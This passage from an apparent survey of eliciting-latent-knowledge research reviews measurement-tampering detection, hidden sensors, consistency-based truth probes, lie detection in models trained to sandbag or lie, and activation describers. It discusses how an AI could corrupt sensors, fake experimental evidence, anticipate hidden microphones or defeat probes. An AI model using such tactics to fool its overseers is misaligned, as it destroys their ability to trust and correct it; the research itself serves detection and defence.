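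The diamond result does not seem to depend on memorising particular tricks, because the probe did about as well on programs whose action templates were missing from its training data. Scores also stayed much the same when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters. This second finding is harder to interpret because it suggests that the model found patterns without relying on what it had learned about code in pretraining, and those patterns may not exist outside template-generated programs.

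### How the probe can learn the wrong thing

In one variant of the stories, the text states whether the auditor's findings will conflict and whether the auditor will see evidence of tampering. The probe failed on this variant, even though these statements should make its training task easier, since it has to recognise exactly those cases. Roger and colleagues think the probe learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether there was any tampering.

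The two questions have the same answers throughout the probe's training data, because the trusted examples contain neither tampering nor evidence of it, and the mixed examples contain both. The answers differ only on fake positives, where there is tampering but nobody would notice it. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator, and agreement among the measurements does not resolve it.

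Retraining the whole model to predict evidence of tampering, instead of training a probe on the measurement predictor, raised the AUROC to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions. The researchers think that learning to predict measurements had made the model track whether the auditor would find evidence. If so, a good predictor of measurements may be a poor source of information about whether they were tampered with. On the original diamond and text datasets, however, retraining the whole model made the results worse.

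The probe can also mistake an attack by someone else for tampering by the AI. Suppose a thief tries to disable the cameras, and the vault's AI protects both the cameras and the diamond. The thief's attempt would probably leave traces of interference, so a detector that looks for such traces may flag the case. The diamond benchmark mostly avoids this problem because its validation set leaves out cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. A detector of tampering and a detector of missing diamonds can therefore both score well on the benchmark, even though the first may raise a false alarm when the diamond is safe.

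### When disagreement is innocent

The method relies on mixed measurements being evidence of a failed attempt. In the diamond data they almost always are, because ordinary actions rarely change one reading and not the others. The same is broadly true of the stories. One exception is a story in which an auditor finds a problem in the transaction records for innocent reasons while the bank confirms the balance. Excluding such cases made no significant difference to the results.

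In 45% of the untrusted examples in the function dataset, the function has an ordinary bug and passes some tests but fails others. A probe trained on these examples learns what a partly working function looks like. The function that returns twice its first argument may look quite different, and nothing marks it as a successful version of the same failure. In the text dataset, the language model that edits the text may happen to produce only one of the three properties, so disagreement between the measurements is again weak evidence.

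Roger and colleagues do not know whether their methods failed on these datasets because the datasets lack this feature of real tampering or because the methods have a weakness. The tampering probe still beat the baselines on the text data, which complicates the first explanation. I put more weight on the function results because programmers already judge code by tests, and the method did worst on this dataset.

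*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up to the benchmark, argues that tampering should still be easier to detect than most mistakes by a weak supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hoping the model will be more accurate than the labels. If the measurements are good enough when nobody interferes with them, the detector only has to find interference, and failed interference may leave evidence. But the paper also concedes that measurement tampering has no definition precise enough to settle whether a given dataset has the right structure.

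One commenter on it pointed out that some bad behaviour shades into good behaviour. A model that learns from users' ratings might get better ones by being helpful, by being pleasant or by manipulating people, with no clear step at which tampering begins. Someone on Redwood's side replied that such grey areas exist but should not lead to catastrophic rewards, given a large enough budget for analysing the measurements. This reply is most convincing for outcomes like a power plant's output, where the owner can measure the electricity and an AI would have to do something quite distinct, such as hacking the meters, to fake it. It is much less convincing for research, where people may recognise good work only after someone has solved the whole problem.

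### Methods that do not need failed attempts

A capable AI may leave too few failed tampering attempts to learn from. If training punishes disagreement among measurements, the AI should produce many real positives, perhaps many fake ones, and hardly any mixed cases. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to get more mixed cases. People could create partial tampering by hand, which should be easier than fooling every sensor at once. Or they could train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for disagreement, in a separate environment where tampering does less harm. Either way, the new failures would have to resemble the original AI's successful tampering.

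Daniels and colleagues developed an alternative, ACE, that uses no measurements from the untrusted set. It trains two classifiers on the same model. Both must give the right answers on the trusted set, where "the diamond is there" and "every measurement is positive" are always true together. On the untrusted set, ACE finds the examples where the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently. This is meant to make one classifier track the measurements and the other track the diamond.

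A person would then normally need a few labels to choose between the classifiers, but none are needed here because the good outcome almost never occurs without good measurements. The researchers therefore allow only disagreements in which one particular classifier answers "no", and use that classifier as the detector.

ACE came within 0.01 of the tampering probe's AUROC on the diamond data. On the stories it did much better than the baselines but not as well as the probe. It might therefore be useful against a careful AI that never leaves a failed attempt behind. However, ACE requires assuming a minimum rate of disagreement between the classifiers, which Daniels and colleagues set at 10%, roughly the true share of fake positives. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. For example, one might answer "no" to all long programs.

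Another approach is to look for cases where the predictor reaches its forecast in an unusual way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that such detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested.

### Misbehaviour by real agents

In the 2023 benchmark, researchers wrote the templates for the diamond programs by hand, and GPT-4 wrote about tampering because a prompt told it to, so neither was trying to deceive anyone. Roger and colleagues wanted later benchmarks to use an AI trained with an incentive to tamper, partly because an AI that carries out the tampering must understand it well enough to make it work.

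*MALT* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains 10,919 labelled transcripts of real agents working on software and research problems. The transcripts cover 21 models and 403 tasks, and include both behaviour that arose naturally and behaviour that a prompt encouraged. METR and several AI companies had already found AI monitors helpful for catching misbehaviour by agents, but they lacked a public collection of realistic cases with known answers for measuring the monitors' accuracy. METR has released 7,179 of the transcripts and withheld those on tasks that are not public.

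To train a tampering probe on transcripts like these, a researcher would also need several measurements of each outcome and enough runs in which those measurements disagree. Software tests are the obvious choice, but an honest agent that runs out of time will also leave a program that passes some tests and fails others. The function dataset has the same problem. It might help to add measurements that an unfinished program would not affect, such as whether the test files have changed.

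### Withheld sensors

Adding sensors can also make successful tampering rarer. In the earlier example with $p=0.9$, going from three sensors to ten would lower the chance of complete success from 73% to 35%. This assumes that the AI has to fake each sensor separately. If all ten send their data to one recorder, the AI only has to corrupt the recorder.

A more ambitious version withholds some sensors from the predictor. The predictor learns to forecast the footage from one set of cameras, while the people who label the reporter's answers also see readings from another sensor, such as a hidden microphone. If tampering falsifies the footage but not the microphone readings, a reporter that relies on the cameras alone will give answers that don't match the labels.

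The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a human simulator that takes the microphone into account. It estimates the readings from every sensor and gives the answer people would reach from all of them, which need not take much more computation. The AI might notice the microphone, or work out from people's past behaviour where they tend to put sensors. If it isn't sure that a sensor exists, it can estimate what the sensor would record and assume that people will see it.

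John Maxwell, who won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's contest, replied that the vault's owner controls the training data. If all of it was collected before the microphone was installed, the AI is unlikely to learn a plan that accounts for that microphone. The owner can also remove records of where people have put sensors in the past.

Maxwell also suggested a way to keep the search for plans from trying to fool the microphone:

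1. Train a model to judge the diamond's location from the plan, the camera and the microphone. Include cases where the camera and microphone conflict and the microphone is right, so that the model learns to trust the microphone about anything near it.
2. When scoring new plans, give this model a fixed recording of an uneventful room in place of the microphone's readings.
3. Search for plans that score well.

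Fooling the microphone can't improve a plan's score, because the recording is the same whatever the plan does. But the score also carries no information about events near the microphone. People would have to listen to the real microphone afterwards, and the plan might still have disabled it by accident. Maxwell described the idea as half-baked.

One response was that hiding a single sensor is easier than hiding the fact that such sensors exist. An AI that knows a lot about human civilisation will know about microphones, and removing that knowledge could make it worse at its job. The owner may not need to hide so much for an audit, because a withheld sensor that catches a few cases of tampering lets the tester check some of the reporter's answers against what really happened, even if it could not make training safe.

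### Sensors that nobody has built

The predictor could also learn to forecast readings from any sensor a person describes. The owner would install sensors of different kinds in random places and train the predictor to produce each reading from the sensor's description. People could then ask for readings from hundreds of imaginary sensors and check them for signs of tampering.

The training data poses a problem because every sensor in it was real. If a predictor is asked about a camera behind the pedestal and knows there isn't one, it might infer that someone has typed a description of a nonexistent camera into the dataset and that something strange is going on. It might then predict what would appear in the dataset in that case, rather than what such a camera would show. This fits the training data just as well and doesn't require the predictor to reason about a situation it knows is false.

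Even correct answers about an imaginary sensor might not help. An AI that searches for sensors and corrupts them would have corrupted that one too, so a correct forecast may be of a false reading. In the extreme case, the AI fills the room with tiny machines that imitate whatever a person would expect. If someone drops an egg, the machines make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk.

Maxwell proposed changing the training data so that the intended interpretation fits it best. The owner films a scene in the room without a microphone, then adds one and films the same scene again. The predictor has to produce the microphone's recording from the first film, so it does badly if it assumes that an absent sensor records nothing.

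Maxwell had a similar method for cases of tampering. A robot arm damages a microphone so it can no longer pick up footsteps. The owner replaces the microphone, someone walks past, and the owner joins the two recordings, with a warning signal during the damage. A predictor trained on the result should learn to give a warning and then go on reporting the footsteps. He compared this to a thought experiment, which people can usually follow without believing the situation is real.

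The reply was that the predictor might instead learn to forecast the process that made the recordings. The owner made them using knowledge of what had happened, which is possible only for events the owner understands. Training a model to answer "What would an ideal sensor show?" is then about as hard as training it to answer "What is actually going on?" Maxwell's method may still extend what people can check in practice, but training could still produce either a direct translator or a human simulator.

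### Follow-up experiments

The owner could also wait until the vault has carried out a plan, then ask another AI to design an experiment that would show if anything was wrong. For instance, the AI might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty even though the footage looks convincing. This goes further than the guard's inspection in the revision test because the experiment can depend on what the owner finds.

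The comparison fails if the tampering also affects the instruments that record the result or the machines that carry out the experiment. An AI may tamper with this equipment even if it needs it for its own work. It could build other equipment for itself, or it could make the cameras show people a normal-looking but misleading video, with the real information hidden in tiny details that the AI can still read.

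An AI that designs experiments may also create the evidence it claims to find. If a long enough series of steps can make any room look tampered with, a suspicious result is weak evidence of tampering. One remedy is to consider only short experiments, on the grounds that revealing existing tampering should take fewer steps than faking it.

An example adapted from the Center's argument shows how this can go wrong. Suppose tampering takes 100 steps, plus ten for each step needed to undo it. If an AI tampers for 200 steps, revealing the truth takes ten. Making an honest room look suspicious takes at least 100, so the tampered room stands out. But if the AI tampers for 2,100 steps, revealing the truth takes 200, and the tampered room looks safer than the honest one.

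Limiting the experiments to simple actions that people fully understand would prevent the designer from faking evidence. But the owner would then rely on people to devise an experiment that exposes tampering by an AI whose methods they don't understand.

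## Using logical consistency to find what a language model holds true

The rules of logic hold no matter what has happened to the cameras. Forecasting tests apply these rules to a model's answers, while Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied them to its activations in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that if a language model tracks which statements are true, some feature of its activations should take opposite values for a statement and its negation, and that few other features would. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for such a feature without using any correct answers.

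### Fitting a probe to pairs of opposites

The method has five steps:

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one out twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
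4. Fit a probe that turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.
5. To answer a question, average the probability for "Yes" with one minus the probability for "No".

The third step matters because the most obvious difference between the two texts is their last word. Suppose the activation is a single number. Ending in "Yes" adds 10 to it, being true adds 1, and being false subtracts 1. "Are cats mammals?" then gives 11 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", while "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" gives 9 and 1. If half the questions have the answer "yes", the average is 10 for "Yes" texts and 0 for "No" texts. Subtracting each average from its own texts leaves 1 and −1 for the first question, and −1 and 1 for the second, so only the effect of truth remains.

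The probe multiplies the activations by weights $\theta$, adds a constant $b$ and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If $p^+$ is its output for "Yes" and $p^-$ its output for "No", training minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$L=\underbrace{\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two outputs sum to one. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term requires one output to be close to zero. Here are some possible outputs for the question about cats:

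| Probe | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls everything false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\theta=3$, $b=0$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| $\theta=-3$, $b=0$ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The partly trained probe gives "yes" a probability of (0.80 + 0.70) / 2, or 0.75. The last two probes give opposite answers to every question but have the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored the answers as given and with "yes" and "no" swapped, then reported the higher accuracy. Choosing the higher accuracy still requires knowing some correct answers.

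### The results in 2022

The original experiments tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions, on subjects from film reviews to common sense. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% on five of the models, leaving out one that had been trained on nine of the ten sets. Asking the same five models directly gave 67.2%, with the cut-off adjusted so that their answers split evenly between the two options. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

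Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models give false answers by starting each prompt with absurd ones, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the models were unaffected by the absurd answers, and starting the prompts with correct answers had much the same effect on UnifiedQA. So although CCS seemed to detect knowledge that UnifiedQA no longer reported, the extra text may just have confused the model. The researchers also pointed out that none of the models had a reason to deceive.

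A simpler method with no consistency term did almost as well, with an accuracy of 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two normalized activations in each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most. Most of the success therefore seems to come from pairing the texts and removing the effect of the last word.

### A probe for animals

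Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued that the loss has nothing to do with truth in particular. To see why, compare a perfect truth probe with one that says "yes" whenever a question mentions an animal:

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe ($p^+$, $p^-$) | Animal probe ($p^+$, $p^-$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
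| Are spiders insects? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The animal probe gets half the answers wrong, but its two outputs always sum to one and are never near one half, so its loss is zero on every question, the same as the truth probe's. The same construction works for any feature that divides the questions into two kinds.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any feature, reversing the probe's outputs on each question where its answer differs from the feature produces a new probe whose answers always match the feature. The new probe has the same loss as the old one, provided the confidence term is corrected. For example, reversing outputs of 0.80 and 0.30 gives 0.20 and 0.70, and the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term falls from 0.09 to 0.04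 because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The corrected term uses the smallest distance from either output to 0 or 1, and is 0.04 in both cases.

These theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find one. CCS uses a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations. If mentioning an animal raised the readings for "Yes" and "No" equally, the outputs would no longer sum to one and the probe would be penalized for using the feature. The probe can use the feature without this penalty only if the network represents it in combination with the final word, so that it pushes the two readings in opposite directions. Theory cannot establish which features a network represents this way, or which of them is prominent enough for training to find first.

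### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested it, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The PCA probe instead separated the prompts by which word had been added, and of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, many did so perfectly. A probe trained on the correct answers still worked, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

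Unlike randomly inserted words such as "banana", opinions are found in real data sets. In the next experiment, each prompt included a character called Alice saying that the review was positive or negative, with her view chosen at random. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's view rather than the review's sentiment. One mention of her view was enough to cause this with Chinchilla. With a smaller model trained to follow instructions, it happened only when Alice stated her view more emphatically and repeated it several times.

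In the experiment most relevant to ELK, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt did not state Alice's view of the text, but it explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies but did well on other topics. The PCA probe mostly gave the right answers, although the activations also formed groups that matched Alice's behaviour.

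Small changes in prompt wording also affected the results. On questions about common misconceptions, probes did better when the prompt told the model to take each question literally. A tester without the correct answers would have had no principled way to choose between the prompts.

### Replies to the critique

Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so a researcher could list them all and work out which one is the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent.

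One could also add logical rules besides negation. They accept that this might rule out bananas and sheds, but expect it to fail with simulated people, because a person's beliefs also obey those other rules.

The probes may not have found anyone's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the experiment with Alice's stated view, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the prompt used the same word twice, "positive" or "negative", or used one of each. Such a probe would still fail to find the truth, but the failure would be shallower and easier to prevent than if it had tracked someone's beliefs.

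*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes extending the original normalization by sorting the pairs of activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to bananas and sheds, this removes the difference between them, just as the third step of CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". The method depends on the distracting feature forming clusters, and it doesn't show whether the remaining feature is the model's belief or somebody else's.

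### Models that answer differently for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies models that have learned to give wrong answers, a case that inserting a distractor into a prompt does not cover. It fine-tunes eight language models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In one task, a model given a Bob prompt places a city in the northern hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich, so it puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. In another, it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

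The main test mimics the situation of someone who has a few trusted cases, such as the builder of a tampering probe. It trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applies it to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The correct answer and the model's stated answer are the same on the training questions but often differ on Bob's, so the test shows which of the two the probe learned.

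Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the best available reading of Alice's knowledge a probe recovers:

$$\text{recovered gap}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor, from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, averaged an AUROC of 0.53, and the ceiling averaged 0.87. The best method, which trained on the correct answers to contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. CCS and the PCA method each recovered 54%, or an AUROC of about 0.71.

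These results partly answer the critique. Probes trained on correct answers followed the truth in the middle layers but sometimes followed Bob in the later ones. CCS and PCA probes rarely followed Bob in any layer. Their performance on Bob's questions was closely related to their performance on Alice's, so a tester could have predicted it without knowing any answers for Bob.

CCS did well only because it had trained on Alice's easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, which should be possible because CCS needs no labels, it recovered only 15% of the gap, and the PCA method recovered 36%. Varied wording also hurt its performance. With one of the models, Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question had the same format and none of it when the formats were mixed. Ending every question with the same request for a factual judgement raised this to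 52%.

The models are easier to probe than a deceptive reporter because they had already learned the right answers in pretraining and needed only a small adjustment to learn Bob's rules. In several tasks the prompt is a question about what Bob thinks, so giving Bob's answer isn't a lie. Still, the experiment shows that a model's knowledge can remain readable when its output differs from it, and that we can test whether a probe tracks the knowledge or the output.

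### Labels that predict one another

Negation is a weak constraint because it relates each statement only to its own opposite. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a much richer one. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), does without a probe and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

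$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all the other labelled examples})-\text{number of contradictions}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of statement $x_i$, $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives it, and $\alpha$ is usually 50 at the start. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. The probabilities below are invented:

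| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label, given the rest | Contradictions | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 0.60 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Honesty and hacking are more harmless | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. The last set is hard to predict because no single idea explains its labels. The third set is the exact reverse of the second and just as logically consistent, but it scores lower because the model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty. That association provides a reason to prefer one of the two opposite sets, which negation could not do for CCS.

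Labelling everything true still wins in this example, because identical labels are very easy to predict. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty for contradictions was often too weak in practice as well, so their algorithm also removes contradictions directly:

1. Start with about eight examples and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the existing labels.
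3. If this causes a contradiction, replace the conflicting labels with the consistent pair that has the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from the second step, returning to old labels as well as adding new ones.

Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the ICM labels were 77.0% accurate at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels and 67.0% for CCS. On common misconceptions, the figures in the same order were 90.9%, 92.0% and 63.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, accuracy was 68.0% with ICM labels and 65.5% with labels by human annotators.

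The comparison most relevant to ELK used a task that people do badly. Human judges shown two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, could tell which was which 60% of the time. A model trained on ICM's labels scored 79.7%, almost as high as one trained on the true answers, so the labels were not just reproducing human judgements.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. The "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, and the model had no information about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. The method finds concepts that already serve as natural ways for the model to sort the examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains ICM's success in the same way. In its account, a set of labels is coherent if it can be described briefly given the model's existing predictions, so preferring coherence guards against odd patterns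 that merely happen to fit the data.

This explanation helps with ELK only if truth is the shortest description, as it probably is in mathematics. But a pretrained model has learned mostly from what people write, so "what a person watching this footage would think" may also have a short description in terms of the concepts it has learned.

### Harder data for unsupervised methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data are too easy. Truth tends to be the most prominent feature in them, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built data sets that break each of these conditions and tested CCS, PCA, a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, and probes trained on easier questions. No method was reliable on any of the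 three problems.

One test of prominence used politicians' statements that differ in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, whether the prompt specified leaning or accuracy. Another test altered one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, for example by adding a character who agreed with it or by changing its punctuation or tense. The more prominent the added feature, the more it hurt performance. These results confirm the earlier critique with newer methods and less artificial distractions.

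The second problem is unavoidable when looking for rare tampering. Canavan and colleagues used computer commands of which 50%, 99% or all were safe. The single-number example shows one way imbalance can damage CCS. If 99% of the claims are true, the average "Yes" activation is 10.98, not 10. After subtraction, a true claim that ends in "Yes" has a reading of 0.02 and a false one has −1.98, so the normalization has removed almost all of the signal from the true claims, which make up 99% of the examples.

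For the third problem, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgements. A good method would score the mathematics as clearly true or false and give the value judgements scores in between. A reporter in the SmartVault would face a similar mixture, since the predictor may have no settled answer to some of the questions people ask. They also tried combining several unsupervised probes, and combining unsupervised methods with training on easy questions. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably.

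### Comparing what a model recognizes with what it says

A tester with some known answers can drop the rules of logic and look directly for a conflict between the activations and the output. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The model sees a multiple-choice question, and the tester records its activations at the end of each option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the tester averages the difference between the correct option and the wrong ones. This gives a direction $w$. On a new question, the option whose activations $x_j$ lie furthest in that direction is the one the model seems to recognize:

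$$r_j=\langle x_j,w\rangle,\qquad \text{conflict}=\max_j r_j-r_{\text{stated answer}}$$

In tests on eight models from five families, all instructed to answer wrongly, the readout identified the hidden correct answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions the models could not answer and 25% for guessing. For models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger or password, the rates were 85% and 93%. When training had removed a model's knowledge of a subject instead of hiding it, the rate fell from 85% to 39%, about the same as for questions the model had never been able to answer.

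When a question has two options and the model lies, the truth is the option it didn't choose. A probe can therefore score well by reading the model's output and reversing it, and one such probe scored 0.985. This is easy to mistake for detecting the truth, so Dingeto's control is worth copying. Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. Its score dropped to chance, but the readout still worked under the same change.

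The conflict score is less effective at detecting deception. It has to distinguish deceptive wrong answers from those caused by a lack of knowledge. On Dingeto's own deceptive model, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the output probabilities. On a password-locked model made by other researchers, the conflict score reached 0.89 and the output-based detector 0.85, while combining them gave 0.93. The internal readout helped most when a model gave its false answer confidently. As confidence rose, the output-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal one's stayed near 0.95.

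The readout needs a list of possible answers and a few questions whose answers are known. As few as ten such questions were enough for one model. The alarm also needs a copy of the model from before anyone trained it to hide things. A developer can train a model to defeat this kind of probe.

### When the output already contains the answer

A gap between a probe's results and a model's answers does not always mean that knowledge is hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe trained on other logical structures distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

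This result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the model's output scores already helped separate valid from invalid conclusions. A model scores every possible answer before choosing one, and the difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887. The difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200, so the model always answered "YES". Raising the cut-off above zero increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect.

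Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to separate three situations. If the difference between the output scores ranks the conclusions well, the model has a badly placed cut-off. If only the probe ranks them well, the knowledge is missing from the output. If neither does, there is nothing for a linear probe to recover. In a task about following an ant through a series of moves, neither ranked the conclusions well on long paths, where the probe scored 0.58. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59, so the activations held information missing from the output.

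The probe's advantage on the logic task nearly disappeared in larger models, falling from 0.076 for the smallest model to 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. Some of the probe's success also came from cues unrelated to logic. A probe given the conclusions without their premises scored 0.82, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible.

These models had no incentive to hide anything, so the small gap is weak evidence about models that do. Dingeto's results suggest that the gap can be large when a model lies with confidence. It is therefore worth checking the output scores before crediting a probe with finding hidden knowledge, especially since the check takes almost no effort.

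### Which group is true, and whose beliefs it contains

Negation lets a tester divide statements into two groups, each containing the opposites of the statements in the other. It doesn't reveal which group is true, and testers can sometimes get this backwards. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, one model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.03, which means the scores separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but reversed the two.

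Burns and colleagues described a way to tell, in principle, which of a probe's two groups contains the false statements, using statements joined by "and". Suppose the probe puts "The diamond is gone" in one group and "The camera feed is live" in the other. One of these statements must be false, so "The diamond is gone and the camera feed is live" is also false, and whichever group contains it is the false one. This method requires the model to represent combined statements properly, and the original experiments did not use it.

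Even if the test works, it only shows which group of statements somebody holds true. A person fooled by frozen footage thinks the diamond is in place and therefore rejects the combined statement, but a predictor that knows the feed is frozen also rejects it.

Their beliefs are equally consistent, so a tester needs something besides logic to choose between them. Known answers can serve this purpose if they include cases where people would be fooled, as the questions with Bob in the prompt did for one kind of error. The blog posts offer some hope that how a model groups things can go beyond human judgement. But the people judging those posts were making difficult guesses, whereas a viewer of convincing footage has a detailed and settled belief that is false. A language model may represent that belief just as clearly as the truth.

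## Checking models trained to describe another model's activations

A probe answers one fixed question about a model's activations. Researchers have trained language models that take another model's activations as input and answer whatever someone asks about them in ordinary English. These describers are the closest thing to the SmartVault's reporter that anyone has built, and testers can already check the describers' answers in cases where the testers know the truth.

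### How a describer works

The approach started in 2024 with LatentQA, which trained a language model to answer questions about another model's instructions by reading its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training questions, hoping that the describer would then cope with questions unlike any it had seen. An Activation Oracle works as follows:

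1. Run the target model, which is the one under examination, on a text. Record its activations at some of the tokens (words or pieces of words), all from one layer.
2. Write a prompt that contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
3. Give the prompt to the describer, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, and add each recorded activation to the describer's own activation at the matching placeholder.
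4. Read the describer's answer.

If $v$ is a recorded activation and $h$ is the describer's own activation at the placeholder, the third step replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This gives the added part the same length as $h$, so the describer can take input from different layers without any adjustment.

Training used about a million examples. Some are questions about the standing instructions given to the target model, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the task is to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. Researchers can check all these answers because they come from text that people can read, just as the SmartVault's labels come from footage that people understand.

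In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a describer without questions or labels. One model describes an activation in words, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training reduces the error. This resembles the contest proposals that a reporter could defeat by hiding a code in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the exact wording probably doesn't contain much of a code.

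Paraphrasing would not remove a code based on the choice of false details, and the descriptions contain many false details. A description might name the wrong king from the right dynasty, for example. Deleting false claims related to the text made the reconstruction worse than deleting unrelated false claims did, so some false claims seem to carry information. Deleting true claims made it worst, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

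### Reading the activations or reconstructing the text

A describer that works like the direct translator answers from what the target model has inferred. One that works like the human simulator reconstructs the target model's input text from the activations, then answers as a reader of that text would. Researchers call this reconstruction text inversion, and training a describer to predict nearby tokens helps it learn this. A describer can also answer from its own knowledge, because it is usually a copy of a model with much the same knowledge as the target.

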